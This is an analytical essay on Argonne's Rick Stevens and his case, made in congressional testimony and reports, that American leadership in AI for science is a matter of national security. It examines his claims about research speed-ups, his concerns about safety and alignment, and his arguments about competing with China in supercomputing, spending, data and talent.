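# Rick Stevens on AI, National Security and Competition with China

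## Who Rick Stevens is and where he has made his case

Rick Stevens is an American computer scientist who directs computing research at Argonne National Laboratory, a federal laboratory outside Chicago. He has spent most of his career on supercomputers. Since 2019 he has also been among the leading advocates of a large government effort in AI for science, meaning AI systems built or adapted for work such as analysing data, running simulations and planning experiments. He has argued before Congress that the United States must lead the world in such systems, that national security depends on it, and that China and others are already competing for the lead. The U.S. Department of Energy (DOE) funds Argonne and 16 other national laboratories. Stevens wants them to do much of the work, so he speaks as an expert but also as a manager whose organisation stands to gain.

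Stevens came to Argonne National Laboratory in 1982. He is now its associate laboratory director for computing, environment and life sciences and a professor of computer science at the University of Chicago, according to the laboratory's current biography, *Rick Stevens*. An Argonne biography archived in 2008 lists him under the same title and describes him as leading the laboratory's work on petascale computers, which do a million billion (10^15) calculations a second. *Rick L. Stevens*, a page from UChicago Argonne LLC, the company that runs Argonne for DOE, also lists him as a former head of the laboratory's mathematics and computer science division. From 2000 to 2004 he directed TeraGrid, a National Science Foundation project that joined supercomputers at several research centres into one shared system. He also uses large computers in his own research, which is in computational genomics,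 much of it on infectious disease.

The goal after petascale was the exascale computer, which does at least a billion billion (10^18) calculations a second. Stevens told a House subcommittee in May 2013 that he had been working on a plan for one since 2007, with colleagues in the laboratories, in universities and at DOE (House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, *America's Next Generation Supercomputer*, 2013). *Statement of Rick Stevens* (2013), his written testimony for the hearing, describes twelve workshops that DOE held as part of the planning. They were organised by discipline, and more than 1,200 scientists and engineers discussed which problems in their fields a faster machine might solve and how fast it would have to be. Stevens later took much the same approach to AI.

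### What the national laboratories do

The national laboratories run equipment that is too large, costly or dangerous for most universities and companies. In slides for a September 2024 conference, Argonne National Laboratory listed a budget of $1.3 billion, a staff of 3,900 and more than 7,000 users of its six research facilities, which include a powerful X-ray source for studying materials and a supercomputing centre. Stevens reported that the computing centre had allocated over 2.1 billion processor hours for 2013 through a single DOE programme. Its users included Pratt & Whitney, which was testing jet engine designs, and Procter & Gamble, which was simulating soap suds.

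DOE also maintains the country's nuclear weapons, mostly for historical reasons. The laboratory system grew out of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. After the war, Congress put civilian and military atomic research under one civilian commission, and DOE took over both in 1977. Argonne opened in 1946 to work on peaceful nuclear power, while Los Alamos and later Livermore designed weapons. Today DOE's Office of Science funds open research, its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) maintains the weapons, and other offices work on energy technology.

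Computing links the open and the secret work. The United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992, so the weapons laboratories came to depend heavily on simulation to judge the condition of ageing warheads. Dona Crawford, then head of computing at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, told the House subcommittee in 2013 that high-performance computing had been a core competency there for over 60 years because of the weapons mission. She said an exascale programme had to be a joint effort of the Office of Science and the NNSA. Stevens uses this combination to argue that DOE is suited to lead in AI. *AI for Science, Energy and Security* (Stevens, Carter and colleagues, 2023), a set of slides by managers from six laboratories, includes nuclear security among DOE's qualifications and describes DOE as the world's largest producer of scientific data, classified and unclassified.

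### Why simulation machines matter for AI

A simulation of the climate or of a burning plasma typically divides space into small cells and time into short steps, then computes what happens in every cell at every step. Making a three-dimensional simulation ten times finer requires ten times as many cells along each of three axes and, as a rule, ten times as many time steps. The finer simulation therefore takes 10 × 10 × 10 × 10, or ten thousand, times as much computation. The Department of Energy's *Advanced Research Directions on AI for Science, Energy, and Security* (2023), a joint report that Stevens helped to lead, gives the same figure and warns that processors no longer improve fast enough to keep up.

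Supercomputer builders met this demand with machines in which tens of thousands of processors work in parallel. The same hardware suits training a neural network, which also requires a vast amount of simple arithmetic that can run in parallel. Training also tolerates less precise numbers, which chips can process faster. Argonne National Laboratory reported that in tests in May 2024 its exascale computer, Aurora, reached 1.012 exaflops on the standard benchmark and 10.6 exaflops on an AI benchmark (an exaflop here is 10^18 operations a second). The computing power available for training and running AI models or for simulation is usually called compute.

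Simulations also supply training data. A surrogate model is an AI model that has learned from many runs of a simulation to predict the outcome without working through every step. In one fusion example in the Department of Energy report, the surrogate ran more than 5,000 times faster than the original code. Surrogates are approximations, so scientists have to check them against the full simulation or experiments, particularly for conditions unlike those in the training data.

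The larger ambition came with foundation models, large AI models trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks, such as those behind ChatGPT. Stevens and his co-authors wrote in the 2023 report that the initial training of OpenAI's GPT-4 had taken months on an exascale platform. They added that by late 2023, Aurora and Frontier, the exascale computer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, would have nearly five times the capacity of OpenAI's system.

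That comparison needs caution. OpenAI did not disclose what hardware it used for GPT-4, and Aurora fell behind the co-authors' forecast that it would provide twice Frontier's capacity in 2023. In May 2024, running on 87% of its nodes, Aurora still scored slightly below the 1.102 exaflops that Frontier had reached in November 2022 on the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the fastest supercomputers whose owners submit results. Both machines also serve many other projects, so they could hardly be reserved for a single model for months. Stevens has since tried the idea as leader of AuroraGPT, a project to build a series of foundation models for science on DOE machines. He described the project in Argonne National Laboratory's *A Large-Scale Foundation Model for Advancing Science*.

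### The town halls and their two reports

Stevens helped to organise seven meetings on AI, which he calls town halls. Argonne, Oak Ridge and Berkeley national laboratories hosted four of them between July and October 2019, and more than 1,000 people came. Three more followed in 2022. In his written statement to the Senate, *Testimony of Rick Stevens*, Stevens (2023) put the total attendance at more than 1,300. Attendees came from all 17 national laboratories, over 30 universities and dozens of companies.

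Numbers like these are good evidence that researchers in and around the laboratories wanted to work on AI, but weaker evidence about national priorities, because many attendees did the kind of research that a new programme would fund.

The first round led to the Department of Energy's *AI for Science*, published in 2020. Stevens was one of three co-chairs, with Jeffrey Nichols of Oak Ridge and Katherine Yelick of Berkeley. They used "AI for Science" very broadly, to cover machine learning, statistical methods, data analytics and automated control wherever these build models from data to advance research. The 16 chapters run from chemistry to computer hardware. A recurring idea is the "self-driving" laboratory, in which robots make and test materials while an AI system studies the results and picks the next experiment. Machine learning could cut the time needed to discover a new class of battery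 material from 14 years to less than five, according to an estimate in the chapter on chemistry and materials.

The co-chairs made fairly modest requests in 2020 and said they were not offering a detailed implementation plan. They suggested that DOE work with industry along at least two roadmaps. One would produce common AI tools for designing, steering and safely operating DOE's scientific instruments. A second would continue to expand the department's leading computers and data systems to support AI software. They thought American leadership over the coming decade would depend on linked programmes in applications, software, mathematical foundations and hardware.

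By the time the second report came out in May 2023, the group behind it had changed. All three co-chairs in 2019 came from laboratories that mainly do open science. The 2023 committee had six members, including Stevens, and half of them came from the weapons laboratories: Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia. The NNSA guided the work together with the Office of Science, and "Security" was now in the title. The committee organised its case around six uses of AI:

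- surrogate models that stand in for simulations
- foundation models that draw together scientific knowledge
- "inverse design", which starts from a wanted property and works back to a material or structure that has it
- the design and control of complex systems such as reactors and particle accelerators
- robotic laboratories
- programming

Some of the examples concern weapons directly. When a weapon component fails, staff can spend months searching design, manufacturing and test documents for the cause. The committee wanted language models to do much of this searching.

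The request had also grown. The committee wrote that in 2019 large gains had seemed likely to come from scientists taking up AI on their own, project by project. It now judged that this would bring only incremental advances while other countries invested in far more ambitious programmes. It asked for focused campaigns on the scale of the Exascale Computing Project, the DOE effort of over 1,000 people that prepared the way for Frontier and Aurora. Each campaign's hundreds of participants would assemble DOE's data, fill gaps with simulation results, train large models and test them. The committee also wanted DOE to deal with the loss of AI researchers to industry. In an Oak Ridge National Laboratory news release about the report, Stevens called DOE "the natural leader for developing trustworthy, responsible AI" for the energy transition and nuclear deterrence.

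Four months later, writing under his own name, Stevens told the Senate that the country would need a project "of similar scale and investment as the Manhattan Project". That comparison does not describe the committee's request, because the campaigns he and his colleagues had just proposed used the smaller exascale project as their benchmark.

### A dated guide to his statements

The two congressional hearings are the fullest record of Stevens's own words. The joint reports contain positions he endorsed with others, and an outsider can't tell which sentences are his. Some of his slides survive from the years since 2024, but much of the rest of the record for that period comes through journalists and press offices.

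- 22 May 2013. The House Subcommittee on Energy discussed exascale computing and a draft bill on the subject by Representative Randy Hultgren of Illinois. Stevens testified beside Crawford, Roscoe Giles, who chaired DOE's advisory committee on scientific computing, and Daniel Reed of the University of Iowa. He warned that other countries, China among them, were challenging the American lead.

- 7 September 2023. The Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee, under Senator Joe Manchin, met to examine recent advances in AI and DOE's role in American competitiveness and security. The committee's page, the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *Full Committee Hearing to Examine Recent Advances in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), lists three other witnesses: David Turk, the deputy secretary of energy; Anna Puglisi, a senior fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and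 Emerging Technology; and Andrew Wheeler, a vice president at Hewlett Packard Enterprise. Turk and Stevens came from the department that would run any new programme, and Wheeler's company builds supercomputers for it, which left Puglisi as the only witness from outside that circle. Stevens's written testimony is the main source for his security argument. On China he was brief, and suggested that his fellow witnesses could go into much more detail.

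- September 2024. Stevens spoke at a supercomputing conference held at Argonne. Stevens (2024), in *Frontier AI for Science, Security and Technology*, his slides, presented FASST, an AI programme that DOE was proposing at the time. They include a list of what had changed between 2019 and 2022, such as the release of language models and the arrival of the first exascale machines. The trade site AIwire (2024) published a reporter's notes on the event.

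- July 2025. He gave a keynote in San Jose at the conference of the Trillion Parameter Consortium, a group working on very large AI models for science, of which he is a founding member. BigDATAwire's *TPC25 Provides Glimpse at Future of AI-Powered Science* (2025) has direct quotations, and AIwire's *TPC 2025 Session Overview* (2025) is a summary. He asked what one scientist could do with 1,000 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks of many steps by themselves), each with the equivalent of an IQ of 140.

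- October 2025. A press release, Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne expands nation's AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships*, has a prepared quotation from him on the merging of AI and supercomputing.

- February and March 2026. By now his subject was the Genesis Mission, the federal AI-for-science programme that President Trump created by executive order on 24 November 2025. DOE leads it, as its director noted in the Department of Energy's *Summaries of Participant Breakout Sessions* (2026). Stevens heads the programme's consortium for building AI models, according to Argonne National Laboratory. The organisers of an online talk on 3 February called him "a key architect" of the mission in their announcement, *Decoding the Genesis Mission* (2026); the phrase is theirs. In March he gave an interview to a trade outlet, which summarised it in GovCIO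 Media & Research's *Inside DOE's Genesis Mission to Power AI-Driven Science*. The summary has him comparing the mission's urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. In 2023 he had written about scale and investment, so the interview is no evidence that he thinks the Genesis Mission is as large as the project he asked for.

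## Why he treats leadership in AI for science as national security

Stevens never laid out his 2023 case as a formal argument, but the parts are all in his written testimony to the Senate and his opening statement at the hearing. Put in order, they run as follows:

1. AI will greatly speed up research, tenfold or more in some cases.
2. The country that leads in AI for science will lead in discovery. It will also get a head start in turning discoveries into products and energy technology.
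3. Economic and military strength rest on that lead.
4. The country that best understands the risks of AI, and best uses AI for security, will shape the world in which it and its allies live.
5. So the United States must lead.

Stevens wrote that AI would speed up discovery "by 10 times or more" in some cases. He also called it quite possible, given powerful enough AI, to make "a century's worth of progress in 10 years". The second forecast is much bolder, because it requires a tenfold speed-up averaged across all of science for a decade. He had in mind a system well beyond the chatbots of 2023. According to Rev's transcript, *Senate Committee Hearing on AI and U.S. Competitiveness*, he told senators that some might call it "a super-intelligence for science".

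He gave the least support to his claim that scientific leadership leads to economic and military strength. He mostly asserted it, much as he had in 2013, when he said that leaders in supercomputing gain an "insuperable competitive advantage".

### Three meanings of "security"

Stevens uses one word for three different things:

- The laboratories' defence work. Models for nuclear weapons research have to handle classified data, so he wanted DOE to have the most powerful models in "secure enclaves", where staff can build, use and test them out of public view.
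- Economic strength, which he expects to come from new products, better chips and new energy technology such as small modular reactors.
- Protection against people who use AI to do harm.

Faster research would help with economic strength, defence work and protection against misuse, but these don't depend equally on being ahead of other countries. Economic strength depends on it directly. Defence work depends on it less, because weapons engineers who want to know why a component failed need a good model on a classified machine whichever country leads. Protection against misuse requires knowing what models can do, and a country could know that without being first in chemistry or fusion. Stevens connects this knowledge to leadership by saying that the laboratories need to have the strongest models in order to evaluate them. The economic argument therefore supports "must lead" most directly,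 though most people probably don't think of economics when they hear "national security".

To illustrate his argument, he told the senators that AI might help find better batteries that use fewer rare earth minerals, which "would improve global security in and of itself". Most rare earths go into magnets, and lithium-ion batteries depend more on lithium, nickel and cobalt, but the same reasoning applies to any scarce mineral. The Bennett School (2026), a public policy school at Cambridge, describes national vulnerabilities over access to rare earths as well known.

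Suppose an AI model proposes thousands of compounds and a robotic laboratory makes and tests the best of them, cutting years from the search. This illustrates the claim about speed. If the laboratory is American, an American company gets a head start, beginning work on a factory while its foreign rivals are still studying the patent. The link to national strength is that the country and its armed forces then need less of a mineral that a foreign supplier could withhold. The example doesn't involve the claim about AI's risks.

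Stevens said "global" security here, which fits the example better than "national" would. Any country that can buy the new battery becomes less dependent on the mineral, so the United States would still get much of the benefit if a laboratory in Japan found the material. The battery is therefore a good reason to do the research quickly, but a weaker reason to insist that Americans do it first.

### Misuse, testing and alignment

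Senator Manchin opened the hearing by describing an exercise at MIT in which students without scientific training asked chatbots to help them cause a pandemic. Within an hour, the chatbots had suggested four possible pathogens and explained how someone might obtain them. Stevens had a similar worry and wrote that some future models would come from groups working in secret, and that a small group with powerful enough tools could develop a new chemical, biological or cyber threat. Manchin asked how to put the cat back in the box, and Stevens said he didn't think anyone could.

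Anna Puglisi, the Georgetown witness, was more cautious. She pointed out that getting from a genetic sequence to large-scale harm takes a lot more biology. That is a fair point about the MIT exercise, but it applies less to Stevens, who was thinking of later systems that plan and carry out experiments. Those systems could take over some of the steps she had in mind, and they are also the ones he wants to build. The faster AI makes research, the more a small hostile group can do with it, so his first premise adds to the danger described in his fourth.

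He told Manchin that two problems needed solving. The first was testing. The National Institute of Standards and Technology had a framework for managing AI risk, but it relied largely on human evaluators. Stevens said, without giving a source, that over 100 large language models were in circulation in China and more than 1,000 in the United States, far too many to check by hand. He wanted to use supercomputers and other AI systems to check them. The second problem was alignment, or how to build models that reliably act in line with human values. "We don't know how to do it," he said, adding that companies, laboratories and universities didn't know either.

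These two answers are hard to reconcile. If nobody can align a model reliably, then an AI examiner may be unreliable too, and someone has to check it. Testing a model that has already been released also doesn't take it out of circulation. Stevens made a similar point when Senator King asked about labels for AI-generated content, saying that an American law would not bind developers in Russia or China. By his count, the United States also had about ten times as many models as China. Much of the testing would still be needed however far ahead of China the United States was.

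### How much faster research has become

Stevens cited AI methods that had made some calculations, in weather prediction and molecular structure, at least 100 times faster. A whole project may speed up much less. If such calculations take up half of a project and the other half is laboratory work that AI leaves unchanged, the project takes 0.5 + 0.5/100 = 0.505 of the original time, a speed-up of just under two times. For a tenfold speed-up, the work that AI does not accelerate must take less than a tenth of the original time.

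In March 2026 Stevens began a test in which he asked AI agents to reproduce scientific papers from DOE's laboratories. The test, which he described in *Building the Future of AI*, a talk at an OpenAI event (Stevens, 2026), gives some idea of how many steps AI can now handle. The agents collected about 100,000 openly available papers, out of some 250,000 published since 2000. They separated the computational and theoretical papers from those that required experiments, then picked at random from the computational group.

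For each batch, a lead agent and about 20 helpers read the papers, made a plan and looked for the data and software. If they couldn't find suitable code, they wrote it. They could run calculations on about 20 computing systems, from machines in Stevens's house to Aurora. A scoring agent rated each attempt out of ten on how much of the paper it covered, and out of ten on how closely its results matched the paper's. The averages were about 7.5 and 8. By the time of the talk the agents had worked through about 200 papers.

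The agents did best on theory, where some replications were perfect, and worst where the original work relied on proprietary software or needed more computing than Stevens could spare. In one case an agent could not reproduce a result, and Stevens told it to look for a mistake by the authors. After about a hundred attempts, it found an error that, when repeated, reproduced the published figures exactly.

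This is impressive, but it was an informal test by someone who helps lead the Genesis Mission. The agents did the work and also wrote the scoring rubric, and Stevens stepped in when they got stuck. More importantly, the agents were replicating earlier work, so they had a known answer to aim at. Stevens guessed that new work with open-ended simulation would take 10 to 30 times as much effort, but said he didn't really know. The test also left out experiments, and he estimated that about 30,000 of DOE's 40,000 scientists are experimentalists.

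Other researchers have found a similar pattern. In *ReplicationBench* (2025), the best models scored under 20% at reproducing astrophysics papers. By July 2026, Hans and Bilionis had reported success in another computational field in *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*. The tasks and grading differ too much to compare these results directly with each other or with Stevens's, but agents have clearly improved a lot in a short time. *ReplicatorBench* (2026), which covers the social and behavioural sciences, found agents good at designing and running computational experiments but poor at finding the new data that a replication needed.

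The microbiologist José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance. In 2024 he described the problem to Co-Scientist, an AI agent built by Google DeepMind, and within two days its top-ranked explanation was the one his team had reached but not yet published. Much of the team's decade had gone into showing that the explanation was right. *Conjecture machines*, a Google DeepMind article about validation as the new bottleneck in science, describes the case.

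A tenfold gain looks believable for research that people do entirely on computers, and Stevens deserves credit for saying so in 2023. A century of progress in ten years would take similar gains at the laboratory bench, which his test doesn't cover. The government has a lower target, which Spears (2026), in *The Genesis Mission*, gave as doubling the productivity of American research and development. Even that worried some people at a Genesis meeting for universities in February 2026. Duraisamy (2026), in *Some insights from the Genesis Mission University Summit 02/18*, reported a concern that the programme might double output and accidentally destroy the conditions that produce the 1% of work that matters.

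### Whether the inventor keeps the advantage

Twelve days after Stevens testified, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding gave another Senate committee a reason to doubt the head start. In *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, Ding (2023) argued that people who rank countries by technology pay too much attention to who invents something first, because long-run growth depends more on diffusion, or how well a country spreads an invention through its economy. He cited an estimate that 93% of productivity gains in rich countries come from knowledge that originated abroad.

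Ding later developed the historical case in a book, which he discussed with Drezner, Wei and colleagues in *Jeffrey Ding’s Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2025). In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemicals, but the United States pulled ahead by using machine tools across its industries. In the 1980s Japan dominated consumer electronics, but American firms then got more out of computers because they used them more widely. These comparisons are fair for Stevens's purposes, since he classes AI with electricity and computers.

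Publishing research also shortens the head start, and Stevens's replication test suggests that AI will shorten it further, because an agent that can rebuild a result from an open paper can do so for a laboratory in any country. Stevens wants more research published. He complained that over half of the work at DOE's laboratories never reaches the open literature, which he said "seems like a crime". He may well be right that publishing more would be good for science, but it would also reduce the laboratories' lead.

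Ding's argument has limits, some of which he stated himself. The country that pioneers a method has an advantage in adopting it, and outsiders often lack practical know-how that isn't published in papers. Puglisi made much the same point when a senator asked her about copying. Drezner objected that nobody can tell in advance which technologies will turn out to be general-purpose, so the theory is better at explaining the past than guiding policy. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen asked whether AI might be a special case because it replaces workers so quickly. The possibility that AI is a special case may help Stevens's argument, because he expects AI to help design the chips for the next supercomputers. A lead in AI could then build on itself in a way that leads in earlier technologies, such as electricity, did not.

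Ding also said that his argument applied less to military power. Classified discoveries don't appear in journals, so whoever makes one has a better chance of keeping the advantage. Spears describes a Genesis goal of this kind, "innovation overmatch", which means dealing with new threats faster than adversaries can. The case for being first is stronger here than it is for batteries. But Ding noted that an army can be the first to field a weapon and still be slow to adopt it throughout its ranks.

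Stevens expected scientists across the country to use some of the laboratories' models, and he told Senator Hirono that small businesses needed better access to computing and AI. Both are forms of diffusion, so someone who agreed with Ding could still support a programme like the one Stevens wanted. They would judge it, though, by how many people used its models rather than by whether the United States became "the undisputed leader", as Stevens hoped.

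### Racing and safety

Stevens wrote that it was time for the country "to take the lead in this race". Five years earlier, in *An AI race for strategic advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had warned that a race, or even talk that leads people to believe in one, could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance and could make conflict more likely. More recent critics, in a collection of essays by a Cambridge project, say that the framing can be self-fulfilling (Computer Weekly, *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*).

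Stevens wanted the United States to have an advanced system before other countries did. He also wrote that the first training run often takes months, and that a team then spends many more months refining the model, evaluating it and improving its safety and alignment. Pressure to be first would fall on the evaluation, because a manager who is behind schedule can shorten it but can't do much about the training run.

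His testimony does contain a reply, because he asked for AI safety research within the same programme and for systems designed with human oversight from the start. He also wanted DOE to give regulators methods for assessing risk, and the effort to help establish "international norms and deterrents" against hostile uses of AI. A public laboratory has no product launch to meet, so it may be under less pressure than a company to release a model early. On this view, the leader has room to be careful and enough standing to persuade others to be careful too.

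That reasonably answers the charge that he ignored safety, but it does not resolve the critics' main worry. Stevens did not say what test result would make the laboratories delay a model, or who would decide if a rival seemed about to overtake them. He called DOE "a trusted neutral party" for assessing other developers' models, but he also expected its laboratories to be a primary developer of models for science and national security, and he named no outside body to assess those. International norms also require rivals' cooperation, and a rival has less reason to accept rules from a country that openly aims to stay ahead of it. Ding told senators that claims that American regulation would let China race ahead "do not hold water", and he doubted that the United States had to choose between caution and its lead.

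## Competition with China in computing, data and talent

China was the rival that most worried Stevens and the members of Congress who questioned him. He spoke about China most in 2013, when countries were racing to build an exascale computer.

### The exascale forecast

When Stevens testified to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology in May 2013, national laboratories had the first, second and fourth fastest computers on the public ranking. He called the United States the undisputed leader, but said that China, Japan and Europe were all working towards exascale machines. China was spending aggressively, and he said many people expected it to retake first place that year with designs based mostly on American components. He also said it planned to switch to its own later.

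Buying more processors would not be enough to reach exascale. Stevens said that scaling up a 10-petaflop machine of the day to exascale would require nearly a gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Dona Crawford of Livermore put the figure at 100 megawatts, which she also considered too expensive. The laboratories wanted to cut power use by a factor of 50 and improve the cost and performance of memory by a factor of 100. They also needed better programming tools, more reliable machines and software that could use far more processors at once.

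Representative Hultgren asked what it would cost to stay ahead. Stevens said that with about $400 million a year on top of existing budgets, an American exascale machine by 2020 was "not guaranteed but feasible". The laboratories had made that estimate a few years earlier, when they had more time. Without the money, he expected the machine around the mid-2020s and guessed that China would probably be ahead by the end of the decade, though he had no accurate estimate of what China would do.

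His short-term forecast came true within weeks, when China's Tianhe-2, which used Intel processors, took first place on the TOP500 in June 2013. Washington imposed sanctions on China's national supercomputing centres in 2015, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 29 No. 12*. The sanctions gave China another reason to do what Stevens said it already planned. In 2016 Sunway TaihuLight, which used Chinese-designed processors, replaced Tianhe-2 in first place.

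Stevens's longer forecast is harder to assess because neither of his scenarios quite happened. Congress funded an exascale programme, but it started late. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which built Frontier, became a partner only in 2016. Senator Manchin later put the programme's cost at $1.8 billion. Spending $400 million a year from 2014 to 2020 would have come to $2.8 billion, though the two figures may not cover the same things. Frontier passed the exascale mark in May 2022, about two years later than Stevens thought feasible with the money and about three years earlier than he expected without it. It used about 21 megawatts, close to what a fiftyfold cut from one gigawatt would give, so the engineering targets proved realistic.

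China seems to have reached exascale first. In 2021 a Chinese team won the Gordon Bell Prize, a leading award in supercomputing, for simulating a quantum circuit on a new Sunway machine at 1.2 exaflops. The team used less precise arithmetic than the TOP500 benchmark requires, so that result alone doesn't show that China was first. But The Next Platform, a trade site, reported in October 2021 that two Chinese machines had already passed an exaflop on the standard benchmark. If that is right, China missed its own 2020 target but still beat the United States by about a year, and Stevens's guess, made eight years ahead, was a good one.

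The owners of those machines did not submit results to the TOP500, so the ranking no longer shows who leads. Manchin said in 2023 that China might have as many as ten exascale computers by 2025, and nobody could check that against the list. In *Testimony of Deputy Secretary David Turk*, Turk (2023) limited his claim to "openly-benchmarked" supercomputers, saying that DOE had four of the ten fastest. The list also omits many of the large clusters on which companies train AI models, and it ranks machines on high-precision arithmetic, which AI training mostly doesn't need.

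Manchin told the 2023 hearing that China had the fastest computers before Congress authorised the exascale programme, and that the United States had regained the lead. He did not mention that an American machine, Summit, took first place in 2018, or that the computer Frontier displaced in 2022 was Japanese.

China held first place on the list for five years, from 2013 to 2018. In the same period, American companies and universities did much of the work that led to today's AI models. That counts against Stevens's 2013 claim that leaders in supercomputing gain an "insuperable" advantage. One could reply that the Chinese machines were hard to program and had few users outside China, but that would mean the size of the fastest machine matters less than who can use it and for what.

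Asked about international partnerships, Stevens said the best opportunity was in open-source software, most of which Americans had written and which somebody would have to adapt for the new machines. Foreign help would make that job cheaper, provided the results stayed open. He opposed deep partnerships in hardware, at least in the near term, because he wanted to keep American manufacturers' advantage. Crawford was blunter and said she could not trust nuclear weapons work to a system built in China. Stevens's distinction between software and hardware is sensible, but he did not mention that open software written for American exascale machines also helps anyone building a Chinese one.

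### What the $26 billion measures

In his Senate testimony ten years later, Stevens offered only a few figures on China. He wrote that hard numbers for its public investment in AI were difficult to obtain, but that estimates were $2 billion to $9 billion a year, and up to $26 billion by 2026. He gave no source. According to Rev's transcript, Manchin also used the $26 billion figure and said it dwarfed the $3.3 billion a year the American government was spending. Turk told the committee $26 billion but wrote "nearly $27 billion" in his statement.

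The number almost certainly comes from a market forecast. IDC's press release *China's Artificial Intelligence Market Will Exceed US$26.7 Billion by 2026* (2022) predicted Chinese AI spending of $26.69 billion in 2026. IDC, a market research company, included purchases by all kinds of buyers, such as banks, telecoms companies and manufacturers. It expected more than half the money to go on hardware, mainly servers, and named customer service software as one of the main uses. It expected local governments to spend $2.51 billion and the central government $1.37 billion, together about 15% of the total.

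The $26 billion covers all spending, so Stevens was wrong to present it as public investment. The line between public and private spending isn't sharp in China, where the state owns the biggest banks and telecoms companies, but a state bank that buys a chatbot for its customers is not funding a national AI programme.

His lower figures probably come from a different kind of study. Acharya and Arnold (2019), in *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, started from the Chinese finance ministry's totals for research and development. They estimated AI's share by searching grant descriptions and calls for proposals for relevant terms, and assumed the armed forces spent a roughly similar share. They concluded, with low to moderate confidence, that the government had spent a few billion dollars on AI research in 2018, and were more confident that it was not spending tens of billions.

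If this was Stevens's source, his figure for "now" was five years old. He had also combined an estimate of public research spending with a forecast of all purchases. His numbers, if read as one series, imply that Chinese public investment would grow between threefold and thirteenfold in about three years, which neither source predicts.

Manchin's American figure has a similar problem. Federal agencies spent the $3.3 billion on AI contracts in the 2022 fiscal year, according to FedScoop's *Federal gov spending on AI hit $3.3B in fiscal 2022*. He was therefore comparing one government's contracts in a past year with what a whole economy might buy in a future one. The $3.88 billion that IDC expected Chinese governments to spend in 2026 would have been a fairer comparison.

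IEEE Spectrum reported that American civilian agencies allocated $1.7 billion to AI research in 2022, and that the Pentagon requested $1.1 billion for unclassified AI research in 2023. Together these come to $2.8 billion, which is in the same range as the 2018 estimate for China. Acharya and Arnold judged that China's government probably wasn't dramatically outspending the American one.

Stevens was right that the numbers are hard to get. The Science & Technology Policy Institute, which advises the White House, could not credibly estimate what China's government as a whole spends on non-defence AI research. Market forecasts have also been unreliable. In 2022 IDC expected global AI spending to reach $301 billion in 2026, but IDC (2026) put spending by businesses alone at $940 billion. China's total may well have passed $26 billion, but that would be weak evidence about its public programmes.

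This removes the best-known number from the argument that Beijing was about to outspend Washington many times over, but it doesn't show that China is a weak competitor. If Jeffrey Ding is right that adoption matters more than invention, a large commercial market might worry Americans more than a large government programme.

### How much DOE's data is worth

Stevens wrote that DOE had "thousands of times more scientific data" than the largest AI models had been trained on. He was arguing that companies would never train deeply on such data, and he made no comparison with China.

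The claim is plausible if data is measured in bytes. Stevens wrote of pooling exabytes of data. A language model might train on ten trillion tokens, or fragments of words, which come to 40 terabytes at roughly four bytes each. One exabyte is a million terabytes, or 25,000 times as much.

The size of a dataset is a poor measure of how much a model can learn from it, though. A detector that records the same kind of collision a billion times produces an enormous but repetitive file. Simulation output is also bulky, and another country with the same code and a large enough computer could generate its own. The most valuable data are probably those that others can't easily produce, such as records of nuclear tests or results from a rare instrument, and these may take up little space. DOE would also have to clean and label its data before training models on them, and Stevens proposed shared repositories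 with common standards for this purpose.

The hearing's main evidence on China and data came from Anna Puglisi, a former national counterintelligence officer for East Asia. She said that Chinese law compels citizens to hand over data when Chinese entities ask for it, regardless of who owns it or what restrictions apply. *Written Testimony of Dr. Divyansh Kaushik*, from a September 2024 hearing on DOE's computing research, quotes one such law, the National Intelligence Law of 2017, which requires citizens to "support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work".

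Puglisi also complained that collaboration had been one-sided. She said China had signed scientific agreements and then failed to share data, open its facilities or be honest about where its scientists worked, and had suffered no consequences. If she is right, the size of DOE's collection gives limited protection, because data can flow from the laboratories to China with little coming back. The laws she described show what Beijing can demand, but she gave no figures for how often it does so or what it has obtained from the laboratories.

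### Chinese researchers in the laboratories

Chinese officials have been open about their interest in the laboratories. Kaushik quoted a passage from Chinese planning for 2016–2020 that names Argonne, Los Alamos and Lawrence Berkeley as models for China's own laboratories.

At the 2023 hearing Senator John Barrasso, the committee's senior Republican, said that more than 4,000 Chinese nationals without American residency had been working in the national laboratories as of 2021. He said that many wanted to collaborate in good faith, but that Beijing could threaten their families. He also gave two different accounts of a report on researchers at Los Alamos. In his opening remarks he said that the Chinese Communist Party had targeted over 160 of them since 1987, and that they had helped to advance military technology after returning to China. Later he said that 162 of them had stolen sensitive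 material, which is a different accusation from going home to work for a foreign military, though that is also a real concern.

Barrasso asked Turk whether the benefits of employing Chinese nationals outweighed the risks. Turk didn't answer directly, but said that nobody who had taken part in a foreign talent recruitment programme could work at a DOE laboratory, and that the department gave extra protection to six sensitive technologies, including AI. He also said that over 90% of the top foreign students who earn AI doctorates in the United States are still there five years later. Barrasso replied that he was concerned about the other 10%.

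He then asked Stevens how the laboratories vetted people from countries of concern. Stevens described background checks and a long approval process that applied even to visitors, and said that the laboratories did "a quite good job". He added that more than 60% of computer science graduate students in the United States were born abroad, and told the senators that the workforce needed for advanced AI "will not function if we prohibit those students from participating".

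That is a strong argument against keeping out foreign students, but Barrasso had asked about a smaller group. The 60% includes students from India, Iran, Europe and elsewhere, and Chinese nationals banned from the 17 laboratories could still work at American companies and universities. To answer Barrasso fully, Stevens would have needed to say how many of the laboratories' AI researchers are Chinese and how hard they would be to replace.

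Other figures support his broader point. Kaushik reported that 59% of top-tier AI researchers work in the United States, but only 20% took their first degree there. China's universities also award about twice as many doctorates in science and engineering as American ones. With fewer graduates of its own, the United States has good reason to accept talented people from abroad, and keeping those from China also reduces the number available to China.

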